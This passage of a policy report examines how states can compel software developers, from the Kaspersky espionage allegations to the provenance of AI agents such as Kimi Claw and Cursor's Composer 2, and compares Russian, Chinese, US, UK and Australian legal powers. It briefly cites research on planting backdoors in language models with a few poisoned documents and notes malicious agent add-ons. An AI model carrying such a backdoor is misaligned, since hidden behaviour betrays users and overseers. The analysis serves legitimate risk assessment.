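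The New York Times then reported the most direct allegation of misuse. It said Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014 and watched Russian government hackers use the company's access to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes and send what they found to Russian intelligence. The Israelis reportedly gave the NSA screenshots and other documents. The Times relied on people whom officials had briefed, and it left open whether anyone at Kaspersky knew.

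The Washington Post's sources said that the Israelis had found NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network, and that the NSA later established that the Russian government had the tools too. How Russia got them was not publicly known. Finding the tools on Kaspersky's servers is weak evidence of spying, because antivirus companies collect malware, including tools like these. The reported transfer to Russian intelligence is much harder to explain innocently, but the public has seen none of the evidence for it.

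A second Wall Street Journal story accused the company itself. According to the Benton Institute's *Russia Has Turned Kaspersky Software Into Tool for Spying*, officials told the Journal that the software had searched for terms as broad as "top secret", and that nobody could have altered it to do so without the company's knowledge. The Journal also described controlled experiments in which US spies monitored a computer running the software and became convinced that it was searching for secrets.

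The Intercept's *How Russian Firm Might Have Siphoned Tools From the NSA* (2017) pointed out that none of the stories explained how the Israelis knew that the people searching were Russian hackers and not Kaspersky employees. A screenshot of what someone typed may not show who typed it or on whose behalf. The newspapers may also have relied on some of the same officials, so their stories should not count as separate confirmations.

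### Kaspersky's account of the contractor's files

Kaspersky gave its version in *Preliminary results of the internal investigation into alleged incidents* and, at greater length, in *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. In March 2014, its analysts found an unknown malicious driver on a computer in the Middle East. They wrote signatures for it and found related files in more than 40 countries. They called the toolkit's makers the Equation Group, which is widely understood to be the NSA.

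On September 11, 2014, Kaspersky's software detected Equation malware on a home computer in the United States. The user had turned on the Kaspersky Security Network, the company's cloud service, and the automatic submission of new samples. On October 4, the user ran a tool for activating pirated Microsoft Office, and the tool contained a backdoor called Mokes. Kaspersky's software could already detect Mokes and would have stopped it, so the company infers that the user had turned the antivirus off.

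The user later switched the antivirus software back on and scanned the computer several times. The software blocked Mokes, flagged a compressed archive as a new variant of Equation malware, and uploaded the whole archive to Kaspersky. An analyst opened it and found malware, what appeared to be Equation source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst reported this to Eugene Kaspersky, who told staff to delete the archive from all the company's systems.

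Kaspersky says it kept only the individual malware files and did not give the archive to anyone. It then required its analysts to delete any classified material they received by accident. Its software last detected something on that computer on November 17, 2014. After the company published its Equation research in February 2015, several more computers containing Equation samples appeared in the same range of internet addresses as the first. Kaspersky took them for decoys and says it collected only executable files from them.

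This account fits what is known about Pho. The user's internet address was in the Baltimore area, where Pho lived, and the dates fall within the period when he kept NSA material at home. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who runs a security firm, said it was "completely viable" that a search for malware would collect source code. In The Intercept's *NSA Worker’s Software Piracy May Have Exposed Him To Russian Spies* (2017), he added that a company with American staff and customers would have good reason to delete documents marked as classified.

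But this account comes from the company under suspicion, which deleted the best evidence of what the archive contained. Williams wanted Kaspersky to release logs with the exact dates of the upload and the deletion. The longer report places the whole incident between September 11 and November 17 but does not give those two dates, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the archive was available to steal. Eugene Kaspersky declined to tell AP (2017) whether he had ever alerted the US authorities, and his company did not immediately provide a copy of the deletion policy.

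Kaspersky said it found no sign of the files leaving its network, but it could have missed a Russian intruder, because the Israelis were inside that network for months before the company noticed. Someone could also have stolen the files directly from the home computer. The Mokes malware gave whoever controlled it access to the machine, and over two months the antivirus raised alerts about 121 other pieces of malware there. A direct theft would explain how Russia got the tools, but not what the Israelis reportedly saw.

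### Telling routine detection, compelled search and infiltration apart

Much of the confusion comes from silent signatures, a standard industry tool that makes antivirus software send matching files to the developer without alerting the user. Developers use them to look for false alarms and to find new versions of known malware. The American company Symantec has used them too.

Searching for an NSA code name can be part of looking for malware. Equation malware contained the NSA's names for its tools, such as STRAITACID and DRINKPARSLEY, and such unusual words are good for finding related samples. The same search could also turn up secret documents about the tools, so somebody watching Kaspersky's network might have seen the same query whether its author was after malware or secrets.

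The phrase "top secret" is different because it doesn't indicate whether a file is malicious. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ employee, defended collecting documents that might contain malicious code, but thought that searching for classification markings alone would amount to foreign intelligence work. Kaspersky says it has never created such a signature. It did find a 2015 signature containing "secret" and "pass", which an analyst had copied from spying malware in order to detect it. The company suggests that a spy looking at the analyst's screen could have misunderstood the signature. That is possible, but there was little time for it to happen before Kaspersky discovered the Israeli intrusion that spring, and it would not explain searches for code names.

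Several observations would help to separate the explanations:

| Observation | Routine detection | Compelled search | Outside infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature matches | Code or names found in malware | Markings, people or subjects unrelated to malware | Either, or nothing unusual if the intruder steals files already collected |
| What leaves a decoy computer | Malware and archives containing it | Clean documents as well | Clean documents only if the intruder controls the searches |
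| Who created the search | An analyst, with a reviewer's approval | An employee acting on instructions | A stolen account or an unfamiliar machine |
| Where the files go next | The company's malware storage | A state agency, with the company's knowledge | An outside server, without it |

A spy on the company's staff would be the hardest to identify, because the searches would come from a real employee's account and managers could truthfully deny knowing about them. Dave Aitel, a former NSA analyst, thought the most likely explanation was either such a spy or a cooperative employee. He called the idea that Kaspersky had come across the code names by chance "ridiculous".

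Tait doubted that Kaspersky would risk sending out signatures designed for spying, because competitors regularly take its signatures apart to see what it detects. Aitel replied that Kaspersky could send them to only a few chosen customers, whose signatures competitors would be unlikely to examine. If Aitel is right, finding no spying signatures in the public set gives little assurance that a high-value target hasn't received them.

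More than one of these explanations could be true. Routine detection may have brought the archive to Kaspersky, after which the FSB demanded it, an employee copied it or hackers stole it. The signatures would then look innocent, and only records from Kaspersky's servers could reveal the misuse. The company would have to supply those records, and it did offer its data for an independent audit. The US government presumably holds the results from the decoys. Rob Graham, the founder of a security firm, described the simplest test, which is to put documents with classification markings but no malware on a computer and see whether the software copies them.

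### The main criticisms and the replies to them

Schneier, in *Yet Another Russian Hack of the NSA*, observed that the first Wall Street Journal article cited unnamed sources and gave no evidence, and no public proof of misuse has appeared since. The best reply came in Kanuck's (2017) *Statement for the Record* to Congress. Sean Kanuck, who had led cyber threat analysis for the US intelligence agencies until 2016, argued that the company's guilt was secondary. Russia could exploit Kaspersky by intercepting its traffic or breaking into its network even if everyone who worked there was honest. He also argued that debating hidden backdoors missed the point, because customers were knowingly paying for a "wide open 'front door'".

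Kanuck's argument justifies caution about the product but not accusations against the company, which some critics have made anyway. In 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling the company's programmes "confirmed as malicious". When a member asked for the evidence, the European Commission answered in 2019 that it had none. The Cipher Brief's *Kaspersky Ban Shows What Can Happen When Antivirus Goes Bad* likewise calls the software "back doored" without offering proof, although the 2024 determination it discusses relied on what Russia could do with the software's access.

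The New York Times reported that Homeland Security's 2017 order rested largely on intelligence from the Israeli operation, not on the anonymous press reports that Kaspersky complained about in its lawsuit. If so, the most important reasons for the order were secret, and Kaspersky never had a chance to answer them. Governments have good reason to protect their sources, and an agency choosing its own software can act on information it cannot publish.

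Secrecy was harder to defend in late 2017 than in 2015, because Kaspersky had long since found the intruders and newspapers had named Israel. Graham said officials could prove their case with the signatures or with evidence that documents had left the decoys. Releasing a signature would have revealed little, since Kaspersky had already sent it to customers' machines. Tait argued that if the company really was working for Russia, keeping this secret did more harm to national security than announcing it would. The government may still have had decoy methods to protect, but private customers had to decide what to do without seeing any of this material.

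One argument against Kaspersky applies to any antivirus company. A former US intelligence analyst told The Intercept that what stops Kaspersky from taking any file it finds interesting is "a moral limitation, not a technical one". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA and GCHQ had studied how to subvert Kaspersky's software, and the New York Times reported that the NSA had exploited antivirus programs in its own foreign operations.

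The reply is that companies with the same technical access can present different risks. Russia had a record of attacking American networks, and The Washington Post described Kaspersky as the only major antivirus company whose data passed through Russian internet providers, which are subject to a state interception system called SORM. Kanuck wanted equally rigorous analysis of products from every country. He suggested that instead of outlawing one company, Congress could bar any product that sends government data overseas or keeps unrestricted remote access to whole networks.

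The ban came while the US government was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Kaspersky had also embarrassed US intelligence by exposing its tools. According to The Intercept's source, NSA hackers needed special permission to break into computers running Kaspersky's cloud-connected software. US agencies therefore had their own reason to want fewer people using it.

Beyer (2017), in *Opening Statement*, told a congressional hearing that concerns had been "brewing" in the intelligence agencies for years. The Washington Post provided better support, reporting in October 2017 that the FBI had been warning major companies about Kaspersky for at least two years. Those warnings began before the election, so the election cannot have caused the original concern, though it may explain why the government acted when it did. The Israelis had reported their discovery by 2015, yet federal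 agencies could keep using the software until late 2017. Either officials were slow to act on strong evidence, or they found it less convincing than the later leaks implied.

### Germany's warning in 2022

Germany provides a clearer test of whether risk alone justifies acting against a vendor, because its authorities did not claim that Kaspersky had misused anything. On March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised people to stop using the company's antivirus software. Its reasoning resembled the US government's and emphasized that Russia could force the company to take part in an attack. This was a warning, so customers could keep using the software.

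Kaspersky asked the administrative court in Cologne for an injunction and argued that the warning was political. The court refused on April 1. It thought that Russian developers might abuse the software on their own initiative or under pressure, and that staff in Russia might be able to access European customers' data on the company's Swiss servers. It also considered continuous inspection of the code practically impossible because the software was so complex and needed such frequent updates.

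The higher administrative court in Münster upheld the refusal on April 28. German law let the BSI warn the public if it had sufficient indications that a "security gap" in a product created a danger. The judges held that antivirus software in principle meets the definition of a security gap because of its privileges, and that only a high degree of trust in the manufacturer justifies recommending it. That reasoning applies to every antivirus company, as critics had pointed out, so the decision depended on whether there was still reason to trust the particular manufacturer. In Kaspersky's case, the judges cited the war, Russia's threats against Germany and Russia's record of cyberattacks.

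On this reasoning, the timing of the warning is part of the evidence. The software was no more powerful in March 2022 than in January, but Russia had more reason to use it against Germany. The courts were deciding on urgent relief and asked whether the BSI had enough grounds to warn people, which is a lower standard than showing that an attack was likely. A compulsory ban would have needed a stronger justification because it would have taken the choice away from customers.

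In December 2017, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised government departments to avoid Russian antivirus software as a national security precaution, but saw no compelling case for giving the wider public the same advice.

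## Who counts as the developer of an AI agent

Kaspersky wrote its antivirus software, sent out the updates and ran the cloud service behind it, so both sides of that dispute could speak of one developer. An AI agent's parts can come from several companies, and each may answer to a different government. People who call an agent Chinese or American are labeling it by just one of those companies, often without saying which.

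### Seven questions about provenance

An agent's provenance is easier to assess as a set of separate questions:

1. Who owns the company that sells it? A controlling owner can instruct the managers, so a state can reach the product through the owner.
2. Where do its leaders and engineers live? A government can most easily fine, search or arrest people inside its own borders.
3. Who trained the model? The trainer had the chance to build in hidden behaviour before release.
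4. Who wrote the client, which acts on the customer's machine?
5. Who hosts the model, and so receives every prompt?
6. Who can update the product, including its flags and standing instructions?
7. Who holds the logs? A state can demand stored records long after the customer has closed the session.

### Kimi Claw

Moonshot announced Kimi Claw, its always-on agent, on February 15, 2026. Moonshot is based in Beijing, and its backers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. But under Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), customers contract with Moonshot AI PTE. LTD., a company registered in Singapore, "and its affiliates". IAPS found that the Singapore company dates from July 2023, four months after Moonshot's founding in Beijing, and that the privacy policy then in use did not mention China.

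Moonshot discloses more in its later documents. In Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026), the Beijing company states that it operates the Kimi website and the Kimi Claw app. The same company issued Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on August 4 and provides for storing users' personal information on servers in China. Any separate policy for a particular product overrides this one, so a foreign customer would still have to ask which policy applies.

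The August policy also lets Moonshot process personal information without consent when national security or a government authority's instruction requires it. Most companies reserve some right to comply with the law, so the clause is unremarkable. Its importance depends on which authorities can give the instructions.

The client has a different origin, because Moonshot built Kimi Claw on OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started before joining OpenAI. Steinberger could propose a change to the public code, but Moonshot chooses which version runs on its own servers. According to IAPS, strangers uploaded hundreds of malicious add-ons to OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, within weeks of its launch. Some could record everything a user typed. That danger comes from the marketplace being open, and it would be the same wherever Moonshot was based.

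People can also run Kimi Claw on their own devices. According to the August policy, this may require permission to use storage, run in the background and use accessibility services. On an Android phone, accessibility services can let an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps, which is privileged access.

Moonshot therefore controls the model, the hosting, the updates and the logs. The Singapore contract doesn't shield any of these from a Chinese order, and if anything it adds a second government that could make demands. Such contracts are common. Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* names a Singapore company as the controller of users' data, and American technology companies often serve Europeans through Irish subsidiaries.

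### The same model on other companies' servers

A customer who runs Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 offline becomes the host, the updater and the keeper of the logs.

Few customers will do this with a model of that size. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, which would fill about 520 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Many organizations will rent the model from another company instead. Databricks, an American cloud company, offers Moonshot's models as part of its own service. If Databricks runs the model, the prompts go to a company that must obey American orders.

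Airbnb similarly runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on a provider's infrastructure in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a congressional investigation. One version powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

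These details weaken part of the case against Airbnb. When the investigation began, Representative John Moolenaar warned that Chinese AI companies could hand over data they collected from Airbnb, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Alibaba has no evident way to collect that data from a model running on another company's American servers. Moolenaar also warned of hidden vulnerabilities in the models, and using American servers does not remove that risk, because Alibaba would have introduced any such vulnerability before Airbnb downloaded the weights.

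### An American product built on a Chinese model

Cursor is a coding agent from the American company Anysphere. In March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for Cursor that can edit files and run commands. Anysphere presented the model as its own, but had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. One of Cursor's founders later admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

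According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose Moonshot's K2.5 as the base for Composer 2 after comparing models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they would run. Cursor then trained K2.5 on a large body of code and gave it practice tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, rewarding good solutions. K2.5 had scored 36.0 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. After so much further training, it is misleading to call Composer 2 simply a Moonshot model. But we cannot tell from a higher coding score whether the training also erased any hidden behaviour in K2.5.

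Moonshot has no obvious access to Cursor's customers. Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used K2.5 through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. During the practice stage, Fireworks ran the model on computers in the United States and Europe.

| | Kimi Claw, hosted version | Kimi K2.5 run offline | Composer 2 at its launch |
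|---|---|---|---|
| Company in charge | Moonshot, in Beijing | The customer | Anysphere, in the United States |
| Trained the model | Moonshot | Moonshot | Moonshot, then Anysphere |
| Wrote the client | Steinberger and other OpenClaw contributors | Depends on the customer's choice | Anysphere |
| Hosts the model | Moonshot | The customer | Fireworks AI, for Anysphere |
| Can update the product | Moonshot | The customer | Anysphere |
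| Holds the logs | Moonshot | The customer | Anysphere, and possibly Fireworks AI |

The answers can change after a customer signs up. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). By the end of November, the product had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). A customer who had checked the owner in March would have had to check again, although the origin of Composer 2's weights had not changed. The next version, Composer 2.5, also started from K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Anysphere has told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but by late November it had not announced a date or a replacement.

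### What the American and Chinese rules attach to

The US defence act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Two of the act's provisions name DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, but they differ in what they cover.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* restricts AI based on who developed it. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require that any AI developed by DeepSeek be removed from the department's systems. The rule also covers AI developed by High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and by companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent. Contractors may not use this AI to carry out defence contracts. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, security testing and mission-critical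 work.

On that wording, the ban covers DeepSeek's weights even on an isolated Pentagon computer that DeepSeek could never contact. This makes sense as protection against a backdoor in the weights, but not against data collection. The ownership test also creates work for contractors, because a supplier's website is unlikely to mention a 20 percent shareholder. The law firm Freshfields advises that complying requires research into an AI product's origins and ownership.

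The same section has a weaker rule for a much larger group: AI companies on certain US government lists, those domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and those under those countries' unmitigated ownership, control or influence. The secretary only had to consider issuing guidance to exclude products that the secretary judged to be a national security risk, and contractors must comply only if that guidance exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* blurs this distinction by describing the section as a ban on systems from those countries. Moonshot's products fall under the weaker rule, and the section does not specify how much further training would make K2.5 Anysphere's model.

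Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing a product, "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. An American company's program that ran a downloaded DeepSeek model might fall outside this wording, although section 1532 would still keep it out of the Pentagon.

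Faisal reports that the US government has since banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, in an October 2026 measure, and that two House committees want the ban extended to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contracts. The committees would have little reason to ask for this if the Pentagon had already excluded all such models, so the secretary has probably not used the wider power in section 1532 to do so.

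Government lists can also change while the software stays the same. The Department of War lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company, and that listing is one of the criteria in section 1532. On July 5, 2026, a federal court in California temporarily suspended the listing's effect on contracts with firms that share a lobbyist with a listed company. In its memo *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the department told procurement officials to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose.

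China's limits on OpenClaw apply to a client and the place where people use it. *Beijing curbs OpenClaw AI use in state firms amid data security fears* (Cygnus, 2026) reported that in March 2026 Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies against using OpenClaw. Some state companies advised staff not to install it on work computers, and in certain cases not to use it on personal devices connected to internal networks. Officials worried that an agent with system permissions could expose confidential files, disrupt work or send data outside.

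These limits would keep OpenClaw off a ministry's computer even if it used a Chinese model and no foreign company could reach it. That would be excessive as a defence against foreign orders, but officials said they were mostly worried about what an agent might do by accident, and that risk depends more on what the client can access than on its author's nationality. The restrictions did not cover the general public, and some local governments, including Shenzhen's, were promoting AI agents at the time. Moonshot was still offering the Kimi Claw app in August. It is unclear whether the limits on state bodies still apply in their March form.

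Other rules use narrower or vaguer criteria. China's industry ministry named particular versions when it warned users about Claude Code in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI*. The GSA, which buys for much of the US government, has drafted a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". A buyer applying that definition to Composer 2 would have to decide whether Moonshot's share of the training disqualifies it.

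### Whether origin is a useful proxy for risk

One reason to use a developer's country as a proxy for security risk is that an organization can easily look up where a company has its headquarters, even if it cannot test the company's model for backdoors. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that current models have tens of billions of parameters or more, which nobody can easily search for anomalies. He cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. China's National Intelligence Law also requires Chinese developers to assist the country's intelligence services.

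Following such a rule can cost much more than checking it. Faisal gives prices of roughly $1.15 to $4.95 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for Chinese open-weight models, against $30 to $35 for Western alternatives. IAPS found a smaller gap early in 2026, when K2.5 cost about one-eighth as much as a leading Anthropic model. Even that gap adds up to a large sum for a company that uses AI in every customer conversation. In July, the committee chairmen accepted that cost, capability and customisation were practical reasons for choosing Chinese models, and called for tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk uses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

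In November the chairmen compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. They recalled in the joint report of the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) that American carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment after a 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions. The comparison suits a hosted service like Kimi Claw, where the supplier stays connected and customers come to depend on it. It suits downloaded weights less well, because they keep working without the company that trained them. Users of downloaded weights could still become dependent, however. The Next Web reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its best models, which might leave a company that had built everything on Qwen with no successor to download.

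Critics of the proxy can point to trusted suppliers whose products were turned against their users. The attacker who hijacked Cline's official update did not need a hostile government to do it. Fedasiuk himself cites the security company Protect AI, which in 2025 found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Suspicious files are not necessarily malicious, but anyone can upload a model there, so a rule about countries would miss much of the danger. These cases show that domestic suppliers still need checking, but not that every foreign supplier carries the same risk of compulsion.

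A buyer who avoided Chinese AI could have approved Composer 2 at its launch, because Anysphere's announcement did not mention the Chinese component. A rule that depends on what suppliers choose to disclose will catch honest companies first. Fedasiuk warns that a general ban, which would cover hidden components too, could include thousands of modified models whose makers have no connection with Chinese security services. He would rather require companies to disclose where they process data, and bar federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information from using AI that relies on servers in adversary countries or accessible to them.

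Nationality does the most harm as a proxy when people apply it to individuals. Suppose that 1,000 engineers in an industry come from one country and that its intelligence service has recruited one of them. A company that refuses to hire any of them turns away 999 innocent people, and it could still hire someone of another nationality who has been recruited. A similar imbalance will exist wherever recruits are rare. Personal ties can matter, because a state can put pressure on an engineer abroad through relatives at home. But nationality is a crude guide to those ties, and a company can protect itself against a recruit from any country by requiring a second person to approve each release.

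It is therefore reasonable to examine an agent more closely because of its country of origin, especially if it is a hosted service, but origin is a poor basis for a final decision when the buyer can find out who hosts and updates the product. A buyer in India or Brazil has the same reason to ask who hosts and updates an American agent, and how much the answer matters will depend on that buyer's relations with the US government.

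### Which facts bear on compulsion

A state's order has an effect only if it reaches someone who can act on the product or its data. The most important facts are therefore who controls the updates, hosting and logs, and where those people live. Ownership matters to the extent that the owner can give those people instructions. For example, Alibaba's backing of Moonshot means little until one knows the size of its stake and the rights that come with it. Server location is weak evidence by itself because staff in another country may be able to log in, as the Cologne court observed about Kaspersky's servers in Switzerland.

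Where a model was trained matters mainly for orders the developer received before releasing it. China could have ordered Moonshot to hide a backdoor in K2.5, although nobody has shown that it did. China could also affect the next version, so a customer who downloads new weights has to consider the risk again.

Other facts that appear prominently in contracts and news reports have little bearing on whether a state can compel a developer. Which company signs the contract mostly determines whom a customer can sue, and where. Steinberger's Austrian nationality and his job at OpenAI don't give Austria or the United States control over Moonshot's servers, though Cygnus suggests that the job made OpenClaw more sensitive in Beijing.

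If a German manufacturer used Composer 2, the United States could give orders to Anysphere, its owner SpaceX, and Fireworks AI at any time during that use. China could compel a change to the weights of the Chinese base model only before Anysphere obtained its copy, although that model would probably attract the most attention.

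## What a state can legally compel a developer to do

A government that can reach a developer's engineers can legally compel them to act and punish a refusal. Governments also get help from companies without ordering it, or break in and take what they want. Choosing a developer from a different country protects a customer against only some of these methods.

### Orders, pressure, voluntary help and infiltration

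Legal compulsion mostly works on companies and people in a state's own territory, although the United Kingdom and Australia also claim authority over foreign companies with local users.

Informal pressure relies on a threat outside any legal order, such as the loss of a licence or the arrest of an employee. CEPA's *The Door Closes on Kaspersky* reports that while the company was defending its reputation abroad, the FSB was holding its head of computer crime investigations in a Moscow prison, and nobody knew what he was telling his interrogators. The arrest may not have been meant to influence Kaspersky, but it gave the FSB access to a well-informed employee without any order to the company. A government can most easily pressure a company based in its own country, but it can also pressure a foreign company that has staff or large sales there.

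Companies also help states voluntarily, out of patriotism or to win contracts. Australian law encourages this by protecting companies from civil lawsuits over help they agree to give. Voluntary help is hard to tell from help given under pressure when the agency making the request could also issue an order.

Infiltration doesn't require the company's cooperation, so it depends least on the developer's home country. The Israelis who reportedly watched Kaspersky's network had no legal power over the Russian company. Kanuck told Congress that intelligence services exploit vendors from any country, but that the laws of a vendor's home country may make it "much easier" for that country's own services. A US agency that replaces a Chinese AI agent with an American one avoids China's legal power over the supplier, but Chinese hackers can still try to break into the American company.

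### Six questions about a legal power

Laws that look alike can give a developer very different chances of refusing. Six questions bring out the differences:

1. What may the state order?
2. Against whom may it make the order?
3. Who approves it?
4. Can the developer contest it?
5. Must the developer keep it secret?
6. Does anyone publish how often officials use the power?

The answers allow a rough grading of how strong the compulsion is:

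- *Request:* the developer can lawfully refuse.
- *Reviewed order:* a judge approves a specific demand, and the developer can challenge it in court.
- *Secret order:* someone outside the agency that wants the help approves at least part of the demand, but the developer cannot tell its customers.
- *Open-ended duty:* the law requires help in general terms, and the security services largely decide for themselves what they need.

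These grades apply to individual powers, since one country can have several. They don't measure how often a state uses a power, or against whom.

| Power | What it can demand | From whom | Who approves | Can the developer contest it? | Secret? | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: 40-FZ and 144-FZ | Information and general assistance | Organizations in Russia | The FSB, or a judge for intercepting citizens' communications | On paper, before a prosecutor or court | Usually | Few |
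| China: National Intelligence Law and Data Security Law | Data and general assistance | Any organization or citizen | The state's own agencies | No independent court | Yes | None |
| US: FISA Section 702 | Communications of foreigners abroad | US communications and cloud providers | A special court approves the yearly rules, not each target | Yes, in that court | Yes | Yearly totals |
| US: warrant under the CLOUD Act | Stored data, wherever the provider keeps it | Providers under US jurisdiction | A judge, for each warrant | Yes | If a court orders it | Many companies publish counts |
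| US: All Writs Act | Help with carrying out another court order | Companies closely enough connected to the case | A judge | Yes | If a court orders it | None |
| UK: technical capability notice | Building or keeping a means of access | Operators serving UK users, including foreign ones | The Home Secretary and a judicial commissioner | Yes, by review and then in a tribunal | Yes | Not for individual notices |
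| Australia: technical capability notice | Building a new means of giving help | Providers with Australian users, including foreign ones | Two ministers | Yes, by expert assessment and in court | Yes | Yearly totals, except for the intelligence service |

### Handing over data and changing a product

An order for existing data requires the developer to search its records and hand over copies. Customers can limit what such an order reveals by sending the developer less data or choosing a host that keeps none. These precautions don't protect them from an order to change a product, which requires engineers to make the product do something it otherwise wouldn't.

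An order to hand over stored prompts differs from an order to make an AI agent open files unrelated to its task. Orders that require a company to pass on new communications as they arrive fall between the two, because they may take little or no new engineering. Orders to stop supplying a product usually come under other laws, such as the trade powers the United States used to end Kaspersky's software updates there.

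### Russia's duty to assist the FSB

Russia's Federal Law 40-FZ sets out the FSB's powers, and Federal Law 144-FZ governs investigative operations. Homeland Security commissioned a report on these laws from Peter Maggs, an American professor of Russian law, while deciding whether to confirm its Kaspersky order in December 2017. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Maggs found that companies like Kaspersky had to comply with 40-FZ and might also have to install FSB equipment for obtaining information stored on computers.

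Maggs also classified Kaspersky legally as an internet service that carries messages between users. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academic researchers, quotes the report's conclusion that Kaspersky therefore had to store data in Russia for the FSB and let the agency monitor traffic between the company's Russian computers and its customers.

Kaspersky commissioned a reply from Kaj Hober, a law professor at Uppsala University who had practised in Moscow. In *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* (January 2019), he argued that the message-service duties did not apply to Kaspersky because it neither carries messages between users nor provides internet access. He also found nothing in 144-FZ that obliges private companies to install FSB equipment.

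These are serious objections to the broader claims, but Hober agreed that Article 15 of 40-FZ obliges private companies, Russian and foreign, to assist the FSB when it asks within the limits of the law. Kaspersky nevertheless wrote in its summary of the findings that the FSB may ask it to cooperate but that the company is "not obliged to do so". The summary may draw on a passage in which Hober notes that investigators work with people who have agreed to help, but it omits the duty in 40-FZ, which matters most to a customer.

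Each expert wrote for one side of the dispute, so the point they agree on is the most reliable. The duty to assist is broad, and whether it covers rewriting a software update is open to interpretation. An agent that sends messages for its users might also fit the message-service category more easily than antivirus software does.

In the Venice Commission's *Federal Law on the Federal Security Service of the Russian Federation* (2012), a translation of Russia's 40-FZ as it then stood, the FSB needs a judge's ruling before it takes counter-intelligence measures that restrict the privacy of citizens' communications. In urgent cases it can start first, but it must notify a judge within 24 hours and obtain a ruling within 48. The ruling can last 180 days or longer, and the FSB keeps the file. People who think the FSB has violated their rights can complain to the agency, a prosecutor or a court.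 An American customer would struggle to use that right without knowing that anything had happened. The rule on communications also may not protect foreigners, because it refers to "citizens".

The check on access to stored data has since weakened. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee approved an amendment to let the FSB copy the databases of organizations in Russia on the order of its own national or regional leaders. Law enforcement had generally needed a court decision for this, according to Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (2025). The FSB must destroy the copies once they have served their purpose. The power took effect on April 1, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *putin Has Turned the fsb into a State Within a State* (2026). Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in presenting the FSB as unrestrained,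 but the date matches the one in the bill.

The FSB may also get more in practice than its formal demands suggest. The Moscow Times (2020) carried a report that the FSB had ordered several large Russian internet companies to give it continuous access to their systems. The claim came from three company sources who spoke to the news site The Bell, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it.

### China's duty to cooperate, and how far it reaches

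Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence work can face detention or prosecution. The law does not list the kinds of help an agency may demand, and it does not explicitly authorize or prohibit ordering a backdoor.

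Article 35 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through "strict" approval procedures, but the law does not require a court's approval. Article 36 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without Chinese permission. A company in Beijing could therefore face an American demand for data that Chinese law forbids it to hand over.

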